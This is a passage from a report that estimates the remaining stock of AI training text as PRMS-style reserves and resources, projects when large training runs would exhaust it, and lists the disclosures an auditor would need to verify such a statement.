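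The PRMS advises against adding classes together without explaining how their risks differ. It allows a combined total under the name "remaining recoverable resources", but anyone who uses the term must also give the figure for each class. Even a total within the contingent class can mislead, because private posts make up 6 trillion of the 8.3 trillion tokens in its low estimates.

The weighted total is an average over many possible outcomes and may match none of them. For example, it includes 6 trillion tokens of lower-grade text, but the developer will get roughly 10 trillion if it loosens its filters and none if it doesn't. The total is also approximate because it adds medians of lopsided ranges, which distorts the sum. Means can be added without this distortion, and here they would be higher.

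### The same statement with open licences only

Much less remains for a developer that accepts only public-domain and openly licensed text.

| Source | Class | Low | Best | High | Chance of commerciality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing open collections | Reserves | 1 | 1.9 | 3.7 | – |
| Web pages with unchecked open licences | Contingent resources | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 40% |
| Speech with unchecked open licences | Contingent resources | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 30% |
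| Public-domain archives, undigitised | Prospective resources | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 5% |

The existing collections combine web text, books, PDFs and transcripts, so they take one row here. This row excludes bought books and private posts because they have no open licence. The best estimate is the size of Kandpal and colleagues' collection before filtering, 7.6 terabytes. The low estimate assumes that filtering removes about half, and the high estimate adds all of Common Corpus without allowing for overlap. Reserves are 87% lower than in the main statement, and the true difference is larger because the open collections include source code, which the main statement leaves out.

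The result also depends on which licences count as open. The KL3M collection excludes text under licences that require people to share adaptations on the same terms. It contains 3 terabytes, or about 0.75 trillion tokens, and almost all of it is government documents.

Transcribed speech adds very little. Kandpal and colleagues chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 470,000 hours of video. At 150 words a minute, that is about 5 billion tokens. *Dynaword* (2025) describes a larger collection of transcripts, YouTube Commons, with 30 billion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues left out this collection because they had doubts about the licences, so the extra text remains contingent until the licences are checked.

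A broad ruling against training on copyrighted text would leave the imaginary US developer in nearly the same position, except for any text it had licensed.

### From a quantity to a date

If demand grows by g orders of magnitude a year, multiplying the stock by k postpones exhaustion by

log₁₀ k ÷ g years

| Growth in demand | g | Delay from doubling the stock | Delay from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
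| 3.7 times a year | 0.57 | 0.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 2.4 times a year | 0.38 | 0.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 1.5 times a year | 0.18 | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |

The fastest rate comes from Epoch AI's dataset tracker, with entries up to August 2025. The middle rate is the historical trend that Villalobos and colleagues used, and growth in computing power gives it some support. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of data would then grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year.

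Recently disclosed growth looks more like the slowest rate. DeepSeek (2026) trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, up from 14.8 trillion for V3 about a year and a half earlier, which is growth of 1.7 times a year. Zhipu's GLM-5 used 28.5 trillion, according to *CypherTurn* (2026), up from 23 trillion for its predecessor six months earlier, or about 1.5 times a year.

The next table uses Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens as the largest disclosed training run and assumes that repetition triples the value of each unique token.

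| Stock counted | Unique tokens (trillions) | Effective tokens (trillions) | Date at 2.4 times a year | Date at 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-licence reserves | 1.9 | 5.7 | Already passed | Already passed |
| Reserves | 14.3 | 43 | Early 2027 | Spring 2027 |
| All classes, weighted by chance | 35 | 104 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| All classes, unweighted | 70 | 209 | End of 2028 | Spring 2031 |
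| Usable web, from Villalobos and colleagues | 100 | 300 | Spring 2029 | Early 2032 |

On these assumptions, the developer's existing text will cover the largest runs for only a few more months. After that, the developer would have to collect more pages, loosen its filters or accept more repetition. Adding the 3.6 trillion tokens of code that Reflection AI collected would postpone the 2027 date by about three months at the historical growth rate.

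The largest run may already exceed 36 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which implies 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. Its tracker lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but 23 trillion for gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released on the same day. A gap this large suggests that at least one figure is a rough inference. If 150 trillion were correct, only the two largest stocks in the table would still exceed demand, and even the 300 trillion would last 0.8 years at the historical rate.

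### Comparison with a single range

Villalobos and colleagues give one total with one range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives even less detail. It puts high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and says that training datasets are already approaching this limit. That figure is within the statement's range for reserves, while the earlier forecast of 100 trillion usable tokens is seven times the statement's best estimate. Both figures can be reasonable, because the 10 trillion roughly describes text that developers have already cleaned, while the 100 trillion includes pages they have yet to collect.

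The statement also shows which uncertainties affect the date. Raising the chance of collecting the remaining web pages from 45% to 90% would postpone the weighted date by four to five months at the historical growth rate. Raising the chance of using private posts from 2% to 20% would postpone it by about a month. Doubling the archive estimate would make no visible difference, even though it is the least certain number in the table.

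Preparing a reserve statement takes far more work than estimating a single range. Villalobos and colleagues worked from search-result counts and public statistics, and they published their code. Reflection AI had to process 245 billion pages, label several hundred thousand documents with a language model and train many small models to compare filters. A developer would also need lawyers to review its rights to each source. Only the developer can prepare a reliable statement, though an outsider can prepare an illustration.

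Even then, some of the apparent precision would remain doubtful, because the line between reserves and lower-grade text depends on the classifier. Two competent developers using different classifiers could divide the same crawl quite differently. Reflection AI tested two widely used public classifiers and its own on a small set of pages chosen to be difficult. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the public classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52, and the company's own scored 0.91.

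### What an auditor would need

Developers disclose the total size of their training data far more often than its composition. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 open-weight model releases against 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure. Data size was adequately documented for 37 releases, composition by subject for three and composition by language for two. No release met the criterion for outside access to the data. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the disclosure score fell 11 times and rose six times.

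To check a reserve statement, an outsider would need:

- the tokenizer and the size of the corpus in bytes
- the tokens left after each stage of cleaning, by language
- the unique tokens and number of passes for each source, including rejected sources
- the legal basis for using each source, with any expiry date or lawsuit
- separate totals for human-written, rewritten and model-written text
- the training tests behind any decision to count borderline text
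- the order in which the developer repeated its data
- digital fingerprints of the data files

The order of repetition changes the effective total. Chai and Xiong found that repeating one portion of the data several times before moving to the next could raise the loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same repeats across the whole run.

Some developers already publish parts of this list. Reflection AI reports unique tokens and average passes for each broad category, from 0.7 passes for multilingual web text to 2.3 for code. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) breaks the data down by individual source and includes sources that the developers considered but didn't use. An auditor could easily misread its "effective" token count, which is the source's size multiplied by the number of passes, with no discount for repetition.

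Fingerprints would let an auditor confirm that the files match the statement. *Think Twice* (2026) describes a training corpus of 806 fingerprinted files with 804,755,808,835 tokens, and the counts for its three training phases add up to that total. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered a file, but not that the developer had a right to use it.

If developers all fingerprinted their documents in the same way, an auditor could also find exact copies held by several developers without seeing the text. Finding near-copies would require a looser kind of fingerprint, like those developers already use to deduplicate web pages. The auditor could then count each document once in an industry-wide total.
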